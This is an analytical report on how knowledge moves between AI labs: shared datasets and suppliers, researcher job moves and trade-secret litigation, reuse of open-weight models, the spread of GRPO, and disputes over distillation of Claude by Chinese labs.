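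The broadest count of dataset sharing in AI is now several years old. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked machine-learning papers to the datasets they used. They wanted to know whether researchers working on the same task, such as recognising faces, were relying on fewer and fewer datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For *n* datasets, where dataset *i* has *x*<sub>i</sub> uses and the average is *x̄*, the formula is

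Gini = sum of |*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>| over all pairs ÷ (2 × *n* × (*n* − 1) × *x̄*)

Suppose a task has four datasets, used 7, 1, 1 and 1 times. The average is 2.5 uses. The popular dataset differs from each of the other three by 6, so the differences sum to 36 when each pair is counted twice. The Gini coefficient is 36 ÷ (2 × 4 × 3 × 2.5), or 0.6, which was also the median across tasks in 2020.

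Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for the size and age of each task, though it rose less in language processing. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses in the catalogue. In the typical computer vision task, about 72% of papers used datasets that other researchers had made for a different task.

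But many of these datasets are benchmarks, and labs that report scores on the same test may have trained on very different material. The catalogue also identified some uses by searching papers for a dataset's name, which introduced errors that the team had to filter out. More recent counts cover only parts of AI. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that research on software for recommending products or films still relies on a few popular datasets.

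The clearest overlap among the largest language models is in web text. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes a free archive of web pages. OpenAI used a filtered version of it to train GPT-3, and Meta did the same for its first Llama model. Their data may still have differed, since each lab chooses which pages to discard and how often to repeat the rest. Newer models are harder to compare because their developers disclose so little. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the full recipe for its training data.

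Some post-training data has moved directly from one lab to another. When DeepSeek introduced the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, it trained on questions related to GSM8K, a set of school math problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. OpenAI had paid for the problems to test and improve its own models, and DeepSeek could use them for free. Training on answers written by a rival's model would instead be distillation.

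Reinforcement learning also needs environments, in which a model attempts tasks such as repairing a program and software checks the results. In the PyTorch Foundation's review of 2025, Joe Spisak, a product director at Meta, lists a common standard for open environments among his priorities. A standard would make environments easier to exchange. Nobody appears to have counted how many environments the frontier labs already have in common.

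### Suppliers in common

Labs can also be connected through the companies that sell them data. Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor confirmed a security breach in which attackers gained access through malicious code they had planted in LiteLLM, a free, shared library that lets programs use different companies' AI models.

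According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The article says the attackers may have obtained details of how the labs train their models. The best-documented losses are of contractors' personal data. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, and reports at least seven class-action lawsuits. The screenshots could show the instructions a lab had given its contractors, but no one has publicly confirmed that they do.

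A supplier might pass knowledge between its customers without any breach, by selling similar data to several labs or suggesting to one lab a type of task that had worked well for another. Specialists could also take what they learned on one lab's project to another's. The reports show that direct competitors used the same supplier and that all three took the possible exposure seriously. They don't show that knowledge spread in these ways at Mercor, or that any lab obtained a rival's methods through the breach.

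### Cottier's ranking and today's labs

In his case studies for Rethink Priorities, Cottier ranked the factors that sped up the development of models like GPT-3. He put the release of open-source training tools third, behind publicity and sponsored compute (chips that a company or government lent or paid for). One important tool was Megatron-LM, which the chip company NVIDIA released in 2019. Meta used it to build OPT-175B, its reproduction of GPT-3, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs used it for a model of similar size.

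Cottier estimates that OPT-175B needed a core team of 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3, and that its final training run cost about $1.7 million in compute, compared with $12 million for GPT-3's. Better chips account for part of the lower cost. He believes public research and free software also made the job technically easier, but he found the software's contribution hard to quantify.

His ranking covers developers with very different resources. Sponsored compute mattered most to groups that couldn't afford their own, and good free tools to those without experienced engineers. Google and DeepMind had neither problem. For today's frontier labs, free software probably saves time without determining whether they can build a model. It may be more valuable to newcomers than it was in 2022, because it now covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

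Cottier's finding that data was not a serious bottleneck now looks less secure. He estimated that GPT-3's unprocessed training text cost about $660,000 (90% interval $270,000 to $1.3 million) and that the project's total compute cost about 31 times as much (interval 7 to 97 times). But most of that text came from the public web, and labs now pay doctors and lawyers to help produce data. One supplier's $10 billion valuation suggests that investors expect labs to spend a great deal on it. Spending on compute has also grown enormously, so data could still be a small part of the budget.

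Lack of access to data can hold a lab back even when the data is cheap. In 2020 any developer could download much the same web pages as OpenAI, but the answers that contractors write for one lab aren't available to its rivals. A rival with enough money can hire the same supplier, and perhaps some of the same specialists, so exclusive data may not give a lab much of a lead. The rival would still need to know which tasks to order and how to grade the answers, and the people most likely to know have already done this work at another lab.

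## Researchers who move between labs

A paper usually describes the version of a method that worked. The researchers also remember which ideas they tried first, how often training runs failed and which settings they had to adjust by hand, but they write down little of this. Economists call such knowledge tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and find it hard to put into words. *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu et al., 2025) describes frontier AI knowledge as highly tacit and fast-moving, which makes it hard to turn into textbooks and courses. It mostly reaches another lab when someone who has it takes a job there.

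According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, and they help recruit other scientists. Judgement about scale is especially expensive to acquire, because a change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a lab can only find out for certain by paying for the large run.

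Recruits can also save a lab a lot of time by knowing what failed, even if they don't reveal any method that works. Suppose a lab has ten equally promising ways to fix a training problem, only one of them works, and it tests them one at a time. It will need 5.5 tests on average. A recruit who has already seen four of the wrong ones fail cuts the average to 3.5. If each test occupies a large cluster for two weeks, the recruit saves the lab four weeks on average.

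None of this produces a citation or a commit, so outsiders have to rely mainly on job histories.

### What a recruit may take

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, where the law bars non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor for some time after leaving. Courts in many other places can also restrict a move on the theory of "inevitable disclosure", which holds that someone in a similar enough job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by a lawyer who handles such cases, explains that California rejects this theory because it would amount to a non-compete. A company that sues a rival there must also show that the rival acquired, disclosed or used the secret, because merely possessing it isn't misuse.

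An engineer can leave one lab and start similar work at a competitor within days, but may not bring the old lab's files. Unpublished design choices, like source code, can be trade secrets, so the engineer also may not use some of what they remember. A lab can check whether a departing engineer downloaded code, but not what they remember.

Google DeepMind, which is based in London, can delay some departures. Fortune (2025) reported that the lab was enforcing non-competes of six to twelve months on some AI researchers.

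### How to build a mobility network

Researchers can turn job histories into a network, much as they do with citations. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from a database of about 535 million employment records and studied the years 2010 to 2022. They labelled a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. When someone's next job was at a different parent company, the researchers drew an arrow from the old employer to the new one and weighted it by the number of people who made the same move that year.

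A move counts as an AI move if the person is leaving an AI job. This includes an AI engineer's move to warehouse management but excludes a physicist's move from an oil company to an AI team.

The simplest statistic is the number of people each firm hires. Li and colleagues also used PageRank, which gives a firm more credit for recruits from employers that are themselves central:

firm's score = 0.15 ÷ number of firms + 0.85 × sum of (source firm's score × share of its leavers who joined this firm)

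Suppose two firms hire ten people each. The first hires ten of the 100 people who leave a hub with a score of 0.2 that year, which adds 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.017, to its own score. The second hires all ten people who leave a minor firm with a score of 0.01, which adds 0.0085. The first firm gains twice as much, whether or not its recruits know anything more useful.

The table compares AI moves with all other job moves. The "core" is the top tenth of firms in each region by PageRank, and the last three rows give the average share of core firms that were still in the core a year later.

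| | AI moves | Other moves |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of firms' share of hires, 2010 | 55.8% | About 83% |
| Top tenth of firms' share of hires, 2022 | 73.0% | About 83% |
| Stayed in the core, United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Stayed in the core, Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Stayed in the core, Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

AI hiring became much more concentrated, though still less so than other hiring. Past success also helped firms slightly more in AI. Li and colleagues estimate that in the United States, a firm with twice as many past AI hires as another attracted about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other workers. But the group of central firms changed faster in AI, and the team concludes that outsiders could still join it. Some of that turnover may be noise, because fewer people change AI jobs and a few hires can determine whether a firm is in the top tenth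 in a given year.

These figures are weak evidence about the frontier labs. The team stopped at 2022 because records of job changes are less complete after that, and it included only publicly traded companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. It also treated all of a parent company's subsidiaries as one firm, so a move from Google Brain to DeepMind wouldn't count. "AI jobs" is also a broad category, and JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American firms in 2022.

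### What employers gain, and what the public loses

In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) tested whether hiring AI workers raises a company's productivity. They used more than 460 million job records covering over 16,000 US firms to estimate how each firm's output depended on its own inputs and on the AI investments of the firms it had hired from. After accounting for workforce size, the gain from other firms' AI investments was two to three times the equivalent gain for traditional information technology.

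Companies benefited from hiring people from firms that had few layers of management and tested new products quickly on users, but they gained little from hiring elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that people at such firms become generalists because they see how a model behaves when customers use it.

A thriving company can afford better recruits, so higher productivity might cause the hiring rather than result from it. Wang and colleagues dealt with this partly by using differences in how strictly US states enforce non-competes, which affect who can move but shouldn't otherwise affect a firm's productivity. That method can't separate cause from effect for moves between OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are in California.

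Baviskar and colleagues also found large gains. They identified about 2,000 elite AI scientists and traced about 22,000 of their students and postdocs into American jobs. Firms that hired these graduates became 8–13% more productive, and the graduates spread across many industries instead of going mainly to the biggest technology companies. But both studies mostly cover businesses that apply AI to something else, and hiring a first AI expert probably changes a manufacturer more than hiring a thousandth changes a frontier lab.

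AI researchers publish less after they leave universities for companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the papers of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. Companies employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. To measure the effect of moving to industry, the study compared people who left academia with people who changed jobs within it, so that both groups had chosen to move. Three years later, those who had gone to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group, obtaining 530% more patents and earning 63% more.

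Patenting rose from a low base. The chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing any paper fell by 30 points. Patents are public, so they reveal some of what a company knows, but they also limit how rivals may use it. The study covers job changes from 2004 to 2018 involving employers of every kind, so it doesn't show that today's frontier labs patent their training methods.

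Publishing also helps companies find people to hire. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Researchers who moved then published less, which the team estimates reduces the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. Employment records still show where these researchers work after they join a company, when citation counts no longer track them.

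### Moves among the frontier labs

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem", in which rivals hire from the same small pool of researchers. Fletcher and Khan (2026) mapped part of that pool by hand in *Pathways to AGI*, connecting about 60 prominent people to around 40 organisations. OpenAI is at the centre of their map, and Google Brain trained many of the people who later built OpenAI and its competitors. Anthropic's founders had typically spent two to four years at OpenAI before leaving.

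The map was bound to look dense, because Fletcher and Khan chose people for their leading roles at these organisations and counted investments and research collaborations as links, as well as jobs. It works better as a guide to individual cases. Jared Kaplan, for example, worked on scaling laws at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, where, according to Fletcher and Khan, the same laws became the foundation of the new lab's strategy. But OpenAI had published the laws, so any competitor could have read them. Kaplan could add the experience of having worked them out, though no map can show how much that experience helped.

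The best recent numbers come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one it lost in the spring of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. At least 60% of those who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months joined a direct competitor, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

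The table shows Zeki's figures next to retention rates that the investment firm SignalFire calculated in 2025. The retention rate is the share of recruits still with the company at the end of their second year, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025).

| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Still employed after two years |
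|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported | 64% |

Hires per departure is a poor measure of loyalty because it depends so much on growth:

hires ÷ departures = 1 + (growth rate ÷ departure rate)

If 10% of the staff left each lab every year, the labs' different growth rates would still give DeepMind a ratio of 3.7, OpenAI 10.7 and Anthropic 16.2. Retention avoids this problem, and by that measure DeepMind did better than OpenAI. However, the retention figures cover all employees, not just researchers. They also predate DeepMind's high-profile losses of 2026, and SignalFire's newer report doesn't update them. Meta's figure is for the whole company, and SignalFire (2026) left Meta's AI lab out of its latest comparison because LinkedIn doesn't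 list it separately.

The number of language-model and multimodal specialists at DeepMind probably isn't falling, although Zeki reports a net loss. Zeki bases this on the specialists making up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 departures it would have lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31. Their share of the staff may still be falling.

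Departures matter more for the spread of knowledge than the net change in a lab's staff. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left. The other 16 still know how they built it, so DeepMind keeps the knowledge while those who left can take it elsewhere.

Secrecy may have contributed to the departures. Zeki's founder told Nolan that DeepMind's position worsened as it tightened its publication rules, which included a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. Researchers who want to publish may leave a lab that stops them, though current and former staff also blamed low morale and better offers elsewhere. If the rules did push researchers out, they slowed the flow of ideas through papers but increased it through hiring.

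### Why press tallies disagree

People without access to job records often count moves from news stories. This method is unreliable, as four automated compilations from the web service Keenable show. *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026) lists 68 moves between January 2025 and 20 August 2026. *The talent war runs one way* (2026) covers one more week but lists only 14. *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) and *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026) cover nearly the same months and list 51 and 27.

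The lists disagree about which labs are gaining researchers. Meta hired or lost someone in 47 of the 68 moves on the longest list, while the shortest shows researchers leaving the big labs for OpenAI and Anthropic. The totals depend on which labs count as frontier labs, which jobs count as research, and which stories the search found. They also depend on whether a list counts people or moves, because some people move more than once. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026), for example, reports that Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI in January 2026 and then joined Google DeepMind in August.

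The main problem is that reporters write about famous people, and a longer list wouldn't fix that. Even 68 moves is only about one for every 300 people Zeki tracks. An engineer who knows how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips may change labs without any press coverage.

### From a move to a transfer of knowledge

Lawsuits can provide more direct evidence. In the summer of 2025, eight people left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that two engineers had copied source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. One of them never started work there because xAI obtained a court order against him and OpenAI withdrew its offer.

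Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she found xAI had pointed to the departures but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI revised its complaint, and she dismissed it again in June, this time without allowing xAI to amend it again. She ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

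The case is good evidence that staff move between labs in groups. It doesn't establish that any of xAI's knowledge reached OpenAI, but it doesn't rule that out either, because it ended before anyone could search OpenAI's systems for the code. Under the June ruling, a lab that starts a conversation about past work isn't, on that basis alone, inviting theft. This matters for researcher moves in general because such conversations are how tacit knowledge would pass from one lab to another.

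Even with access to a rival's systems, a lab might struggle to prove that a stolen file had improved a particular model. Beck Reed Riden points to an earlier dispute over self-driving cars in which WeRide relied on timing. A competitor founded by WeRide's former chief executive had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently so fast. This argument is harder to make against OpenAI or Google, which have large teams working on similar ideas and often release new capabilities. Apple's current suit against OpenAI, in which Apple says OpenAI has hired 400 of its people, wouldn't help labs prove such a claim either, because, as Lowenstein Sandler notes, it isn't mainly about AI models.

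How much a recruit can pass on also depends on how recently they left. DeepMind's embargo lasts six months and its reported non-competes last up to a year, which suggests it expects some secrets to lose much of their value in that time. The exact settings for one model may be useless by the next generation, but a sense of which experiments are worth running at large scale probably stays useful longer. A rival would need a steady supply of recruits to stay current, and the short stays that Fletcher and Khan describe would provide one.

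Recruits also need resources to apply what they know. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab included several people who had led the post-training of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models, so they brought much practical knowledge. Three of them returned to OpenAI together in January 2026, about 15 months after the founding began. Fletcher and Khan suggest that the new lab may have run into obstacles, that OpenAI may have made better offers, or that OpenAI's resources may have suited their research better. Fortune (2026) adds that labs of this kind can't afford to match the largest companies' pay packages for many employees.

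It is hard to tell whether recruits help a lab catch up or join labs that are already improving. Researchers told Axios that they care about computing power and influence as well as pay. A lab that has just raised billions of dollars can offer all three, and it would probably have improved even without its rivals' staff. Li and colleagues found that listed firms whose position in the hiring network rose sharply were later worth about 10% more than similar firms, but they acknowledge that better business prospects might have attracted both the recruits and the investors.

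Money doesn't guarantee results either. Wang and colleagues note that Meta reportedly offered some researchers $200 million to $500 million in 2025, and cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division that October. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

Non-competes could provide a cleaner test. Some people who leave DeepMind can start at a rival immediately, while others must wait up to a year. If recruits speed up the projects they join, teams whose recruits could start immediately should have progressed faster than similar teams whose recruits had to wait. An outsider would need to know how long each person waited and what they worked on afterwards, and the labs publish neither.

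## Models built from other labs' weights and outputs

A lab can also benefit from a rival's model without hiring anyone who worked on it. If the rival has released the weights, the lab can download them and continue training them. If the rival only sells access, the lab can distil the model by training its own model on the rival model's outputs. Reuse of open weights is reasonably well documented in public, though mostly for small models. The evidence of distillation is mainly in the source lab's logs, and governments and companies now dispute what those logs prove.

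### Family trees of open models

Most developers of open-weight models share them through Hugging Face, which hosts about two million models. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of the model they started from and what they did to it. They may have fine-tuned the original model (trained it further on new material), quantized it (stored each weight less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware), attached an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes how it behaves), or merged it with other models.

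*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected these tags for 1.86 million models and linked each model to its declared parents, producing family trees that each start from an original model. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members across five generations. Developers made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantizing, and only two of those 18 have descendants. Some lines of descent elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most children.

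These trees include only what developers declare. They contain about 191,000 fine-tuning links, roughly one for every ten models on the site, and nobody knows how many are missing because uploaders left the tag blank. Different sizes of the same release also count as unrelated, because the trees track copies of weights and not shared know-how. For example, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters belong to separate families.

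In about 15% of roughly 320,000 parent-child pairs, the models had different licences, and the child's terms were often looser. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. A developer who worries about breaking a licence has a reason not to name the parent model.

### Whose models people download

A family tree counts an unused derivative the same as one that thousands of people run. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) measured use through Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

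Automated software still inflated the download counts for old models. The tests for vLLM, for example, kept downloading OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone was using. The team therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

| Who uploaded the model | Share of downloads since 2020 | Share for models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
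| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Organisations in China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Organisations in the United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. In the most recent year, DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen team 4.6%. The largest share, 16.4%, went to the LM Studio community, which mostly repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. Downloads of its versions of Qwen models count toward "international or online groups", so the table probably understates how much people rely on Chinese models. In their charts over time, Longpre and colleagues credited the original model's developer instead, and they consider both methods valid.

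More recent figures from OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to many different models, also show heavy use of Chinese models. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese developers built seven of those eight. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, because its customers are a limited group and its figures favour models that are hard to reach elsewhere. The figures also count use, so they don't show which model families developers build on.

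Most of this activity is far from the frontier. The median model that people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's size. Lineages are good evidence that small developers save a lot of work by starting from someone else's weights. They can't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google learn anything from open models, because closed labs don't have to upload their models or disclose which models they built them from. A frontier lab would probably gain little from an open model's weights, because the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

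### Finding a parent that nobody declared

If two models' weights are both public, an analyst can compare the files directly. Pretraining starts from random numbers, so two models that developers train separately end up with unrelated weights, even if the design and the data are the same. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. One simple measure is

relative difference = size of (A's weights − B's weights) ÷ size of A's weights

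where the size of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose model A has just two weights, 3 and −4, which gives a size of 5. A fine-tuned copy might have 3.1 and −4.1, for a relative difference of about 0.03. A separately trained model with weights of 4 and 3 would have a relative difference of about 1.4. Real models have billions of weights, and at that scale two unrelated models of the same overall size nearly always come out close to 1.4, so a much smaller value is strong evidence of common ancestry.

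Comparing weights can't by itself show which of two models was built from the other, or whether both were built from a third, though release dates often help. The comparison becomes less reliable after long further training, and it only works on models with the same layout. It also can't detect distillation, because a model can be trained on another's answers without starting from its weights. Laufer and colleagues relied on tags and descriptions, and mention that future studies could use weights.

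Analysts can compare closed models only by their behaviour. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, describes a technique called "slop forensics". The analyst collects a large sample of each model's writing, finds the words and phrases it uses unusually often, and arranges the models in a tree by how many of these they share. One such tree could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini.

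Ho is unsure how much to trust this evidence, and adds that some people suspect Anthropic of training on DeepSeek's outputs. Word habits can also spread without distillation, because the web now contains a lot of text from ChatGPT and similar products, and a lab that trains on web pages will pick up some of those habits by accident.

### A method that spread from an open lab

A closed lab is more likely to borrow an open lab's methods than its weights. The reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek's R1 is a convenient one to follow, because it has a distinctive name, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the training procedure compares each attempt's score with those of the whole group:

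advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four attempts are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it gets about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so a rare success has a larger effect. GRPO is a modified version of PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. PPO normally needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict each attempt's score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

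Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3, and the French company Mistral used it with several changes for Magistral, according to their technical reports from the spring and summer of 2025. Both reports credit DeepSeek's method by name, so independent discovery can't explain the similarity. Mistral released the weights of the smaller Magistral model but kept the larger one closed, so a method from an open lab had reached a closed commercial model within five months of R1's release.

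The leading closed labs, which don't include Mistral, don't publish how they do reinforcement learning. Ho argues that they can copy open developers at least as easily as the reverse, and that this is why they still follow the academic literature. They may have tried GRPO and adopted it, or found that a method they already had worked better. Even if they adopted it, they might not depend on it much, since the memory it saves matters less to a lab with plenty of chips.

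### How distillation works

Google researchers introduced distillation in its modern form in 2015 as a way to fit a large model's abilities into a small one. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the smaller model, or student, so that its probabilities match those of the larger one, the teacher, by reducing

loss = − sum over possible tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

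Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%. The student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is the most plausible wrong one. People who use a closed model usually receive only the text, so their student is trained only on "Canberra", without the probabilities of the alternatives. The formula still applies, but with 100% on the token the teacher produced. Ho notes that calling this second version "distillation" is, strictly speaking, inaccurate, but it is what people usually mean by the word in disputes between labs.

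To distill one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a developer collects questions in some area, such as programming, and has the teacher answer them, preferably with its reasoning written out. The developer removes answers that fail a check and fine-tunes the student to reproduce the rest. The teacher can also write new tasks or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

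Labs routinely distil their own models. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google, which distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. She explains that distillation can't copy a whole model, because it supplies training data and the developer still needs a base model and the rest of a training process. Copying a whole model would mean stealing its weights, which for a leading model probably take up several terabytes.

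### What Anthropic has reported

A single distillation request looks much like any other request, so the source lab has to look for patterns across many. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the signs the company looks for in the use of its model, Claude, including huge numbers of nearly identical prompts aimed at one narrow ability and groups of accounts that act in coordination. Anthropic used technical details of the requests to work out which lab was responsible, and some of these details matched the public profiles of senior staff at that lab. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

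In that post, from February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude to train their own models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most concerned programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

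Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further activity by seven Chinese labs and gives much larger numbers. The daily averages in this table assume the activity continued throughout each period.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
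| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

An exchange with Claude did not necessarily become a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, saving at least some of them for training. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software, which would have saved its engineers time even if it had never trained a model on Claude's answers. But the counts leave out transcripts that labs obtained elsewhere, such as those Anthropic says SenseTime bought from data vendors.

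The logs are good evidence that labs used Claude on a large scale, provided Anthropic has identified the labs correctly, but much weaker evidence of how much this improved the labs' models. Anthropic says that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than those in the logs, but it gives no figures. It also competes with the labs it accuses and favours restrictions on chip sales to China, a policy that looks more effective if the labs' progress comes largely from copying.

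### The accused labs' replies

Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. This report is more specific than the public claims that followed R1's release, but it doesn't establish what DeepSeek did with the data. When TechInformed covered Anthropic's February accusations, none of the three labs had responded.

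The argument intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

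Moonshot denied that K3 was a distilled copy. In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, credits the model's performance to the company's own new designs, including changes to how the model handles long texts and passes information between its layers. Moonshot says its architectural changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised Moonshot for releasing the weights, accepted that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance.

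Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The timing is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, but a weaker one against the suggestion that Moonshot added some of them late in post-training. It doesn't address the possible use of earlier Claude models. Anthropic's September account supports a broader version of the charge than Kratsios's. In it, Anthropic says that Moonshot sent requests mainly to Opus, another Claude model, and that Zhipu was the lab that tried to distil Fable and gave up.

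By the end of September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Earlier that month, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had issued a joint warning about six Chinese companies. MeriTalk reports that, according to the agencies, the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024.

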